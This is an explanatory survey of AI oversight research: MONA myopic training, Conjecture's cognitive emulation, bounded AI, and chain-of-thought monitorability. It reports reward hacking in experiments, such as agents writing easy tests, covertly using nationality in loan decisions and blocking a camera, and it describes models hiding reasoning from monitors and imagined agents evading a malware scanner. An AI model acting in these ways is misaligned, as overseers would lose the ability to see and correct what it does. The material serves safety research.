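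Both agents tried writing tests like these during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to do it. It scored higher than MONA's agent in training, but its programs did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. This happened because ordinary training rewarded the test-writing step for the marks the program earned afterwards, which reinforced tests that were easy to pass. MONA rewarded tests only for being valid and correct, so they stayed varied, and the agent had to solve more of the actual problem to pass them.

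Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what the agent explored, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a model that is trying to write good code from the start.

In the second task, the agent had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers had made up the applications so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

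The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent, but the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality. MONA's score was about the best possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change.

The third task, the camera game, was small enough for the researchers to calculate what an agent should do for any number of future steps it took into account. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the number grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job well, but even with large errors there was some number of steps at which it succeeded without hacking. The researchers could see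 where hacking began in this game, but developers who could not recognise a hack would not know how far ahead they could safely let the agent look.

The experiments are good evidence that removing credit for later rewards can prevent multi-step hacking when everything else stays the same. They are weaker evidence about human oversight, because automatic scores or calculations stood in for the overseer and no person had to judge whether a plan made sense. The language models also worked through only two steps, while an agent running a business might take thousands.

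Farquhar and colleagues thought better monitoring would be enough for the AI systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them, but they expected this to change. They imagined an agent, trained to make money, that discovers it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner would probably catch the code. But if developers trained the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought about compression.

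### How much the overseer may learn from results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Suppose an AI manages a shop over the winter, and its owner measures success by the takings up to the end of February. The AI proposes buying a large batch of very cheap umbrellas, which will sell well and fall apart in March. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide how much approval an action deserves, starting with the safest. Applied to the shop, they are:

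1. The owner works out how they would run the shop for the rest of the winter, and approves the order only if it would help them.
2. The owner predicts how useful the order will be if the AI goes on running the shop, without seeing what it does next.
3. The owner asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The owner runs the shop for the rest of the winter, either for real or in a realistic simulation, and bases the approval on the takings.
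5. The AI runs the shop for the rest of the winter in a simulation, and the owner bases the approval on the simulated takings.
6. The AI runs the real shop, and the owner calculates the approval from the actual takings, just as ordinary training would.

With the first two methods, the AI is rewarded only if the order looks wise to the owner. The low price might fool the owner, but that would be a single-step hack. The third method lets the AI use plans that only the forecasters understand. But the forecasters may correctly predict high takings without mentioning that the umbrellas will break, and the owner would then unknowingly reward the hack.

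The fourth method again rewards any hack that the owner might complete by accident. An owner who thinks the umbrellas are sound will sell them and see high takings. But a plan that works only if somebody forges the accounts will earn nothing, because the owner is very unlikely to forge them. With the fifth method, the AI can complete the hack itself, so it is rewarded for every hack except those that rely on something missing from the simulation. The sixth method is equivalent to ordinary training and has no benefit.

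The researchers tested an approval of the fourth kind in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a fixed model decided on it, and the quality of that decision determined the approval for the rewriting. Training still optimised only one step, so the agent could not gain by cooperating with its later self, but it could gain by influencing the fixed model. The decisions soon depended on nationality again.

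The theorem shows why this happens. MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later events by ensuring that they cannot affect its current reward. If the overseer waits for those events before deciding how much to approve, they affect the current reward again, and the agent has a reason to control them.

The overseer can still take a long time over a decision during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could hold tournaments or commission research projects to decide on approval, even if these would be far too slow to use while the AI is working. The agent could then learn from judgments that nobody could have made on the spot, as long as those judgments did not depend on what happened after it acted.

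### A trained model as overseer

People could not rate every action in a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to predict what an overseer would approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the camera game. He first examined results that Farquhar and colleagues had released from training a neural network to play it. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did what the researchers intended in 7.7%. Under MONA with exact approval, it hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

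Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple trained models. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to the hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

These figures do not show that trained overseers are safe, or that they cause such a large drop in performance. The runs with exact approval used about a million training steps, while this one used 1,536, and Heath ran most of his set-ups only once. He thinks the agent had not trained enough, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, it might learn either to do the task or to hack.

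The trained overseer also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because one of its models had learned from examples of hacking. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer cannot recognise. A more relevant test would train the overseer only on people's opinions of which moves looked useful, then check whether the agent could learn the task without finding moves that these people had wrongly approved.

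### Hacks that need only one step

MONA does not prevent a single bad action that looks good. In the programming task, the agent could read its own ten tests and write a program that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this would defeat their method, and argue only that a hack within one step is often easier to detect and prevent than one spread over many.

Byrnes also expects the explanations that come with each proposal to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and outright false where the auditor can't check them. A reader of Christiano's original proposal raised an extreme case. If an AI showed a simulated copy of Hugh a description of every possible action, it would eventually find one that brainwashed him into approving. The reply was that Hugh ought to be smarter than whatever process generates the proposals, although even a simple process would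 find his mistakes if it searched long enough.

Smaller steps leave less room for such tricks. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm. In a conversation, one reply is a natural step. But even a very short step can do great damage, as when one command deletes a company's records.

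Developers could also compromise between MONA and ordinary training by counting the rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. The agent would usually become more capable but also have more room for hacking, though neither effect is guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that considers one step ends with 91 points and an agent that considers two ends with −91, because the path that looks better over two steps has a worse final result.

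A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks. If the overseer happens to approve the first steps of a hack for some other reason, the agent may end up one step away from completing it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks, because the agent is unlikely to stumble on one that works in the real world.

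### Goals that the approval did not teach

MONA also cannot remove a goal that the AI has picked up elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues mention that such a goal could come from developers' own efforts to give a model a certain character.

Byrnes describes how training an AI on approval could give it long-term goals. An auditor's expectations are related to what really happens, so predicting the likely effects of a plan helps predict whether the auditor will approve it. The AI will therefore learn to forecast the effects of its proposals, and may come to prefer some effects over others. If it gave up approval now for a later gain, training would correct it. But as long as the effects it prefers are also the ones that auditors like, training will strengthen the preference. The AI's preferences and the auditors' might diverge only in an unfamiliar situation, where a very capable AI could do irreversible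 harm before anyone could correct it.

Karnofsky is more hopeful. He thinks such goals are noticeably less likely to cause trouble than training that directly rewards unintended results, and he sees a significant chance that they will not be a problem at all. Byrnes would rather look for ways to shape the AI's motives directly, and does not see how rewarding approval would make that easier.

### Whether short-sighted training is worth the trouble

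Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has few advantages to justify the extra work for the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until a reply shows whether sending the email was a good idea. In myopic training, the overseer has to predict this immediately. If the overseer waits for the reply before approving, the agent again has a reason to manipulate what happens in between.

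Ngo also showed that developers can convert any system of approval into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour best. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, the reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* max *M*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. Each reward is the approval for the present action minus the discounted value of the highest approval available next. Suppose an agent adds up all its future rewards and always takes the most approved action from the next step on. Each later approval then appears once as a gain and once as a deduction from the step before, so they cancel. Only the approval for the first action remains, and the agent does best by choosing the action with the most approval now, even though it is counting rewards for the whole task.

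The conversion shows that the method's safety does not depend on the short horizon, since an agent trained on every later reward would behave just as well if the rewards came from the same judgments. But converting approvals into rewards does not save the overseer any work, because nobody can calculate the rewards without first knowing the approvals. In a related reply to Ngo, Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, argued that approval already identifies which actions deserve credit, so converting it into rewards would only force the agent to work this out again.

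Ngo's other main point was that an overseer who wants a capable agent will end up approving dangerous plans. Suppose the agent's job is to collect berries, and the overseer approves whatever they expect to lead to more berries. Money and influence would help the agent collect more, so the overseer would have to approve plans to acquire them. An overseer could refuse, but Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice the problem equally well in ordinary training could also penalise it there.

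Shah replied that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. An overseer who saw an agent trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove, and the agent would learn not to try. He also mentioned an AI that drove a racing boat in circles to score points, though nobody watching would have approved of its next turn. He thought small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, but small errors in approval are unlikely to. He agreed with Ngo that an AI trained myopically may still think about the distant future.

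Ngo and Shah still disagreed about how overseers judge actions. Ngo expected that overseers of an agent able to find new strategies would have to predict the outcome of each action and decide how good it was, in which case they might as well wait and see. Shah thought that people usually rely on habits and rules. For example, they refuse to kill one person to provide organs for five others, and they don't calculate the consequences first. He also expected overseers to be more capable than the agents they judged, because AI would help them.

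## Building AI that works the way people think

An overseer's approval changes what training reinforces, but the trained network is no less opaque. Some researchers would rather build the limit into the system itself, so that people know from its design what it can do and how it does it.

Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, made the most explicit proposal of this kind in February 2023. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company says its systems should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It calls such a system a CoEm, short for cognitive emulation.

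### Copying the reasoning and not the brain

A CoEm would copy the logic of human thought, which Conjecture contrasts with simulating a particular person's brain neuron by neuron. People might trust such a simulation because they trust the person and the copying process, but they could not understand it any better than they understand a brain. A CoEm has to be understandable in itself. It may contain neural networks, as long as each does what human reasoning would do at that point and any side effects are accounted for.

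Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works well without anyone knowing why, which covers most of modern machine learning. It accepts that a useful system will need some Magic, but wants developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. It compares this approach to Rust, a programming language that rules out certain dangerous uses of memory by default. Programmers who need them must mark that code "unsafe", so anyone looking for the cause of a fault knows where to start. Ought's idea of limiting the hidden computation in each step has a similar purpose.

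If developers know what every part does, they should be able to predict what the whole system can do. With ordinary language models, they find out afterwards. Conjecture notes that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Developers who can't list a model's abilities can't tell when a new version has become dangerous.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) roughly outlines how to build such a system. Developers write out how people do a task, build a specific module for each part, and use language models sparingly, each trained for one predictable job. Users can read and edit the resulting workflow. A firm that vets suppliers, for example, might use one module to find a supplier's accounts, ordinary software to calculate its debts, and a language model only to summarise the auditor's remarks, so that only the summary would involve Magic.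 Conjecture concedes that these systems will be less powerful than superintelligence, and says this is intentional.

### Replacing the clerks

Conjecture offers a test of whether developers have built a CoEm. If CoEms replace the people in any arrangement, the arrangement should still work much as before.

The test matters because laws and institutions assume human limits. Conjecture claims only that societies have long experience of how people behave and how to contain the damage, not that people are naturally safe. In its view, ordinary laws will not work for very capable AI because nobody can ensure it stays within the limits those laws assume. If a CoEm did stay within them, existing rules would still apply.

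Suppose a bank has one clerk prepare each large payment and another approve it. The rule works because two people seldom make the same mistake or trust each other enough to steal together. If the bank replaces both with copies of one CoEm, the copies will share every blind spot, even if each reasons exactly as a good clerk would. If they also run a thousand times faster, a fraud that would take a clerk a year of continuous work would take them less than nine hours. To pass the test, the bank would have to control how many copies it runs, how fast they run and how much they differ, as well as how each one thinks.

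The test is also hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal. Conjecture expects developers to be able to leave out most human emotions, values and desires while keeping the system's ability to work on whatever task it is given. But it also says that social and legal rules assume emotional limits and an interest in self-preservation. The threat of prison, for example, deters a clerk who wants to stay free. A CoEm without such desires might be more honest than the clerk, but the law would lose one of its main ways of influencing it.

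### Handicapping the machine

Five years earlier, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed handicapping AI to keep it at or below human level. Video-game designers already make computer opponents miss their first shot to give the player time to react. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted similar handicaps for artificial general intelligence.

Some of these are limits on hardware. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, so the AI's short-term memory would have room for two or three. It would pause before responding to a complex image and take longer to decide when it had more options. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider it unsafe to give the AI enough storage for an offline copy of Wikipedia. That threshold is outdated. A language model with eight billion parameters is small by current standards and is not superintelligent, but at two bytes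 per parameter it takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly the size of Wikipedia's compressed text when they wrote.

Other handicaps are errors of judgment. People underestimate how long their plans will take, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that the same bias would stop an AI from successfully planning a takeover. People also overestimate how many others are watching them, and an AI with this bias might behave as well under light supervision as under close supervision. They advise caution because biases can also make the AI irrational. A bias that stops an AI from planning a takeover would presumably also make it worse at useful planning, such as scheduling hospital staff.

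None of these handicaps shows how the AI thinks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want supervisors to see which processes are running and how much computing power each uses, but that information doesn't explain why the AI takes an action. They recognise that an AI on slow hardware might still think better than people, because it could use its hardware more efficiently than the brain does. They also admit that an AI so heavily constrained may not be generally intelligent.

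### Readable plans from unreadable planners

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing work among AI systems without limiting how capable or opaque any of them can be. He starts from how organisations handle large jobs, such as building a factory, by separating planning, decisions, work and auditing. In an open agency, several AI models propose plans under human guidance, other models criticise and compare the plans, and different systems carry out the chosen one in small steps, with budgets and schedules. The protection comes from keeping these roles separate and from having a written plan, since one system has to describe the plan well enough for another to act on it.

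Drexler is more cautious about whether people can read the plans. He says they may be able to, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Strictly enforcing that suggestion would impose a comprehensibility limit on plans.

But the discussion under his post shows how easily such a limit could fail. One reader asked about using nanotechnology to reverse ageing, which would involve far more tiny machines than people could oversee. Another answered that the instructions would probably run to terabytes, so other AI systems would have to check them. No person would then understand the plan, even though it would be fully written down.

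### Human-level, human-like and human-understandable

These designs differ because they aim at different properties. A system is human-level if it achieves about as much as a person, human-like if it reaches its results the way a person would, and human-understandable if people can follow why it does what it does.

A computer that multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers by the method children learn at school is working in a human-like way that is easy to understand. But it finishes the million single-digit multiplications in a fraction of a second, while a person would need weeks. Chess players are human-level and human-like by definition, but they often can't say why a move looks right.

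One reader of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, an amateur chess player, described this from experience. The reader looked only a few moves ahead, no further than they had as a beginner. Most of their skill was a sense of which moves and positions were good. That sense came from playing games and solving puzzles, and nobody could pass it on in words. The reader recognised the same thing in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that combines an opaque neural network with a search through possible moves. If that is right, AlphaZero may already be good at chess for much the same reasons as people are.

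This is one player's introspection, but Conjecture concedes the main point, since its definition of Magic includes a lot of human intuition. Wherever people rely on intuition, the developers of a CoEm can either imitate it with a neural network, which leaves that part of the system opaque, or replace it with explicit rules, which may do the job much worse. Conjecture itself mentions that Deep Blue needed a lot of custom human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero.

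| | Human-level | Human-like | Human-understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player's intuition | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| School multiplication by computer | Far above | Yes | Yes |
| Artificially stupid AI | At most | In its limits and biases | Not necessarily |
| Open agency | No upper limit | Not required | Its plans, with caveats |
| CoEm, if it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the remaining Magic |

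An overseer who wants to catch a bad action before it happens needs a system that people can understand. Laws that assume human limits work only if the system is human-level, and in many cases human-like too. Another reader of Conjecture's post pointed out that the human level is not fixed. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. A CoEm that thought exactly as people do might still find methods that take it well beyond what people can do today.

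### Criticisms and replies

Several readers complained that Conjecture had not said how to build a CoEm. The company had withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One reader objected that if anyone knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left. The outline from July 2023 only partly answered this, because it did not explain how to write out the reasoning behind work that people do by intuition.

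Others doubted that CoEms could compete. One thought they would be harder to build than any other kind of general AI, and recalled that earlier attempts to program human-like reasoning had achieved little until researchers turned to deep learning. A reader with a background in neuroscience liked the approach but guessed it would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. Someone replied that a rival to the Human Genome Project started nearly seven years after it, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. The rival caught up because its technology was faster, but Conjecture describes its own path as slower.

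Another objection was that users could easily remove the limits. A single human-level system working at human speed does little that a new employee couldn't. One critic argued that a thousand of them, each running a thousand times faster, would amount to a different AI system, and that Conjecture had no plan for aligning it. Connor Leahy, who then ran the company, said in an interview that he expected a CoEm could easily be made superhuman by changing some settings, and that it would then no longer be safe. A rival could therefore copy the design and leave out the restrictions. Conjecture hoped only to make a safe outcome possible for people who were careful, and had never claimed to prevent misuse.

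Some readers also objected that people are hard to interpret and often behave badly. The reader with the neuroscience background replied that developers could inspect and edit every connection in a CoEm, restore an earlier version and repeat the same test thousands of times. That would make it much easier to control than a person, but developers can do all of this with an ordinary language model too.

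### From human-like AI to programming tools

By the end of 2024, Conjecture was offering tools for programmers. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argue that AI has broken a useful link between improving a technology and understanding it. Someone who builds a faster aeroplane usually understands aeroplanes better, but AI developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Leahy and Alfour want developers to treat AI as software that people design, test and maintain.

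The version on LessWrong, Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, divides the work into five phases, the last of which is Cognitive Emulation (CoEm). The first two phases had led to products that people could try: Tactics, a platform for putting short AI programs online, and CTAC, a programming language with built-in access to language models, which the company called an early proof of concept. Conjecture also wanted to train "empty" language models that had learned patterns but no facts, so that developers could add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. This was too expensive, so the company instead studied how to predict what further training would do to existing models. Conjecture reported a fair amount of work on CoEms, but left its account of human cognition and how to achieve it for later.

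One of Conjecture's inspirations was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People can read what the system has learned because it is stored in these programs rather than in a network's numbers. But the collection became untidy as it grew. Early programs had sensible names such as "craftChest", while later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A person could still read any one program, but would have found it increasingly hard to keep track of them all. Conjecture's third phase was meant to prevent this.

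A reader complained that Conjecture was neglecting the catastrophic risks it used to talk about and was now attacking AI-generated art and useful coding tools. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. The roadmap does not describe a finished CoEm, so it gives no evidence on whether one could pass Conjecture's replacement test.

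### Bounding what the AI can do

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post by Mateusz, also aims for predictable limits but does not require an AI to think like a person. It proposes systems that are very capable in one domain and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. The bounds apply to a system's effects inside and outside its domain. The less certain people are about those bounds, the more easily they must be able to interrupt the system.

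One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. A person, or an automated system that is not AI, would check each experiment for safety before the assistant ran it. Mateusz thinks some bounded systems already exist, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is neither human-level nor human-like, and biologists can use its predictions without understanding how it made them.

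Mateusz lists CoEms as a related idea. Conjecture hoped that CoEms would greatly speed up AI safety research, but Mateusz allows automating only the parts of it that people can reliably check, because people can bound an AI's effects only in a domain they know well.

The proposal works only if useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. As evidence, Mateusz cited OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Mateusz warned that such accidental gaps might not last, and general-purpose models have since improved so much that these gaps offer little protection. Developers could create gaps deliberately, for instance by training a drug-research model without material on politics or society that might help it manipulate people.

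Some jobs may require the same knowledge that makes harm possible. Mateusz wants an AI programmer that can write software but cannot deliberately put security holes in it, but anyone who knows how to avoid a hole also knows how to leave one. Mateusz also asks for very extensive tests, or formal guarantees where the risks are high, so the protection would come from checking the code rather than from limits on the programmer's abilities.

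## Keeping the AI's reasoning in readable language

A CoEm would be a new kind of system, but the reasoning models that developers already sell could serve part of the same purpose, because they work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language. If a model has to write out its reasoning to plan something difficult, people can read the plan.

### Why hard problems end up on the page

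*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this property to the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top of the stack can return to the bottom for more work only if the model writes it down as a token, which it then reads in on the next pass.

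Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each can carry out one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The network can do 100 steps before it has to write something, so it must write down intermediate results at least nine times to finish a calculation of 1,000 steps. Real layers don't match steps this neatly, but a fixed number of layers still limits how many steps in a row the network can do before writing.

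None of this guarantees that people can understand the reasoning in the text. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned to use words from an enormous amount of human writing.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the need to think out loud from the habit. A model that can name the capital of France without reasoning may still write two sentences of reasoning first. Reading such text can be useful, since models that cheat on a task often write openly that they are doing so. But training can discourage the habit, whereas a model that needs to think out loud must keep doing so until it can manage without it. Korbak and colleagues think models probably need to reason this way to carry out many of the most dangerous acts, such as sabotaging their developers' work or copying themselves to other computers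 unnoticed, because these seem to require long planning. They leave the question open. Some harmful acts take little thought, and there will be more of them as people trust AI with more high-stakes work.

A model's need to write out its reasoning becomes a comprehensibility limit only if somebody reads that reasoning and blocks actions when they can't follow it. In practice the reader is usually another AI, called a monitor, which flags suspicious passages so that the developer's system can block the action or pass it to a person. Researchers therefore speak of monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing.

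A model can be monitorable without being comprehensible to people. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers might study whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people find unintelligible. If AI monitors can, monitoring could continue even if models were no longer limited to reasoning that people understand.

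### Three conditions

Written reasoning works as a limit only if people can read it, it reflects the computation that led to the action, and the model cannot do the work without it.

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers works out how to divert some of the money. If its written reasoning has drifted into a shorthand that nobody understands, the overseer can't read the scheme even though it is all written out. If the agent writes a clear account of checking invoices while it works out the scheme inside its neural network, the overseer can read every word and learn nothing about the theft. And if the agent can plan such a scheme without writing it down, an honest record now gives little assurance that later records will be honest, because the agent could leave the scheme out as soon as it had a reason to.

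Each condition needs its own test. Emmons and colleagues have a language model score a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). High scores on both don't show that the text reflects the model's computation. To test that, researchers such as Radhakrishnan and colleagues alter the text and check whether the answer changes. To test whether a model needs the text, researchers make it answer without writing any reasoning first.

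In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a finer version of the alteration test to find which passages affected the answer. They gave hard science questions to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then cut off each chain of thought at successive points and had the model continue from there. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 42% of the chains contained a consequential passage. In the others, the model may have spread the work over many small steps, or its answer may have been fixed from the start and the written reasoning unnecessary.

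If a model can't solve a problem without writing, it must be using at least part of what it writes to solve it. But Korbak and colleagues point out that the text might still contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

### What the researchers asked of developers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a developer released a model without readable reasoning, the published results would at least put that decision on record.

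These requests fall short of a comprehensibility limit, because a developer can weigh monitorability and still give it up. Korbak and colleagues hesitate to ask for more because they think a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought as it is could rule out better safety methods, such as process supervision.

That example shows a conflict between two ways of keeping AI comprehensible. Developers can grade a model's chain of thought for making sense, as in process-based supervision, or inspect it as a record of the model's computation. Grading gives the model an incentive to write sensible text whether or not it reflects the computation, so the text becomes weaker evidence of what the model is really doing. OpenAI has chosen to inspect the chain of thought rather than grade it.

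The damage presumably depends on what the grading rewards or penalizes. A model has little reason to conceal anything when it is rewarded for using standard notation, but it has a strong reason to hide a shortcut if mentioning the shortcut is penalized and using it still earns reward.

Indirect pressure can also change the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give answers that please people may change its reasoning as well. If users can see the reasoning and complain about it, the company has a motive to make it look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation about whether to show it to users.

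### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A change in the network's design could remove the need for a model to write out its reasoning. Before a transformer picks a word, it computes a long list of numbers, and picking the word discards most of the information in that list. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds the numbers directly into its next round of computation.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 64,000 bits, none of it in a language that anybody reads. The 100-layer network in the example could run a 1,000-step calculation from beginning to end without producing a word. A network can also reason for longer unseen by passing information through the same layers several times before writing each token.

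A model of either kind might still write out its reasoning, since it would have learned from human text. But it would not need to, so the overseer could no longer infer that a difficult plan must have left a trace. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible. How much would have to stay visible is now a practical question, because safety researchers suspect that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

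### Can models control what they write?

Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning might be able to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of this ability in 13 reasoning models. The researchers created over 13,000 tasks by taking problems from five established benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools, and adding an instruction about the reasoning to each. For instance, the model might have to reason only in lower-case letters or avoid certain words relevant to the problem.

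Leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models had generally understood the instruction, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it but still didn't correct themselves. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

Low scores are reassuring because concealment usually has to succeed more than once. If an agent had to disguise ten separate stretches of reasoning, and had a 15.4% chance of disguising each one, it would disguise all ten about once in 130 million tries. This calculation assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, but a model that had learned to disguise one stretch would probably be able to disguise the rest.

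OpenAI does not know why the scores are so low or whether they will stay low. The test is also indirect, since a model that is poor at avoiding a word on request might still be good at hiding a bad intention.

The study found that larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Training one small open model on mathematics cut its score by more than a factor of ten, which suggested that further reinforcement learning might make models easier to monitor.

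Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported less reassuring results. It measured how well models can control the text of their chain of thought, as the March tests had, and how well they can reason without writing anything. Both abilities make a chain of thought less useful to an overseer. It found that reinforcement learning can increase control, and so can training on text that other models have written. The March result for one small model is therefore a poor guide to reinforcement learning in general.

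They also found that models reason better without writing when the underlying network has lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without writing. The researchers call both of their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

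draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are closely linked, and calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. If the link holds, developers do not have to adopt an exotic design to lose the limit. They can lose it by making ordinary models better at predicting text, which they have been doing from the start.

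The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Hidden reasons without a monitor to hide from

Models may hide their reasons even when training doesn't punish them for being open, so developers may not be able to keep the text honest just by not penalizing it. Farquhar and colleagues found evidence of this by accident, in the loan experiment they had designed to test MONA.

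In that experiment, a monitor was supposed to penalise the agent for mentioning an applicant's nationality when it rewrote the application. The researchers found that they had reversed the penalty's sign in one run, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same as with the penalty. The agent still relied on nationality without openly mentioning it, even though mentioning it would have earned it more reward.

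The researchers suspect that ordinary safety training had already made the model very reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision. Later training built on the model's existing tendencies, which included avoiding the subject. The researchers see a wider danger in this sequence. If developers first train a model never to reason about deceiving people, and then train it on tasks that reward deception, the model might become deceptive without ever writing a deceptive thought.

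The explanation is a guess. The finding doesn't transfer directly to a reasoning model's chain of thought, because the agent had no private space to reason in and the text it wrote was a document for its own next step. The task was also easy enough that the agent didn't need to spell anything out. Nobody yet knows what happens when a model is reluctant to write a thought down but can't do the task without writing it.

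### A game between a prover and a checker

Developers can also train a model to write text that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics.

The researchers first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As training went on, these judges became slower and less accurate. They did worst on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

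The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover wrote solutions in a role chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

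The next round trained a new verifier on the earlier provers' solutions as well as ordinary ones. Each verifier was therefore trained on mistakes that the previous one had missed, and a helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could distinguish from increasingly convincing wrong ones.

Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof explains the design, but it doesn't guarantee the result for real networks, because it assumes that the prover could be any function and no real network can be.

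The game worked when the verifier model's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover model's. At a ten-thousandth, the game became unstable to train, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next.

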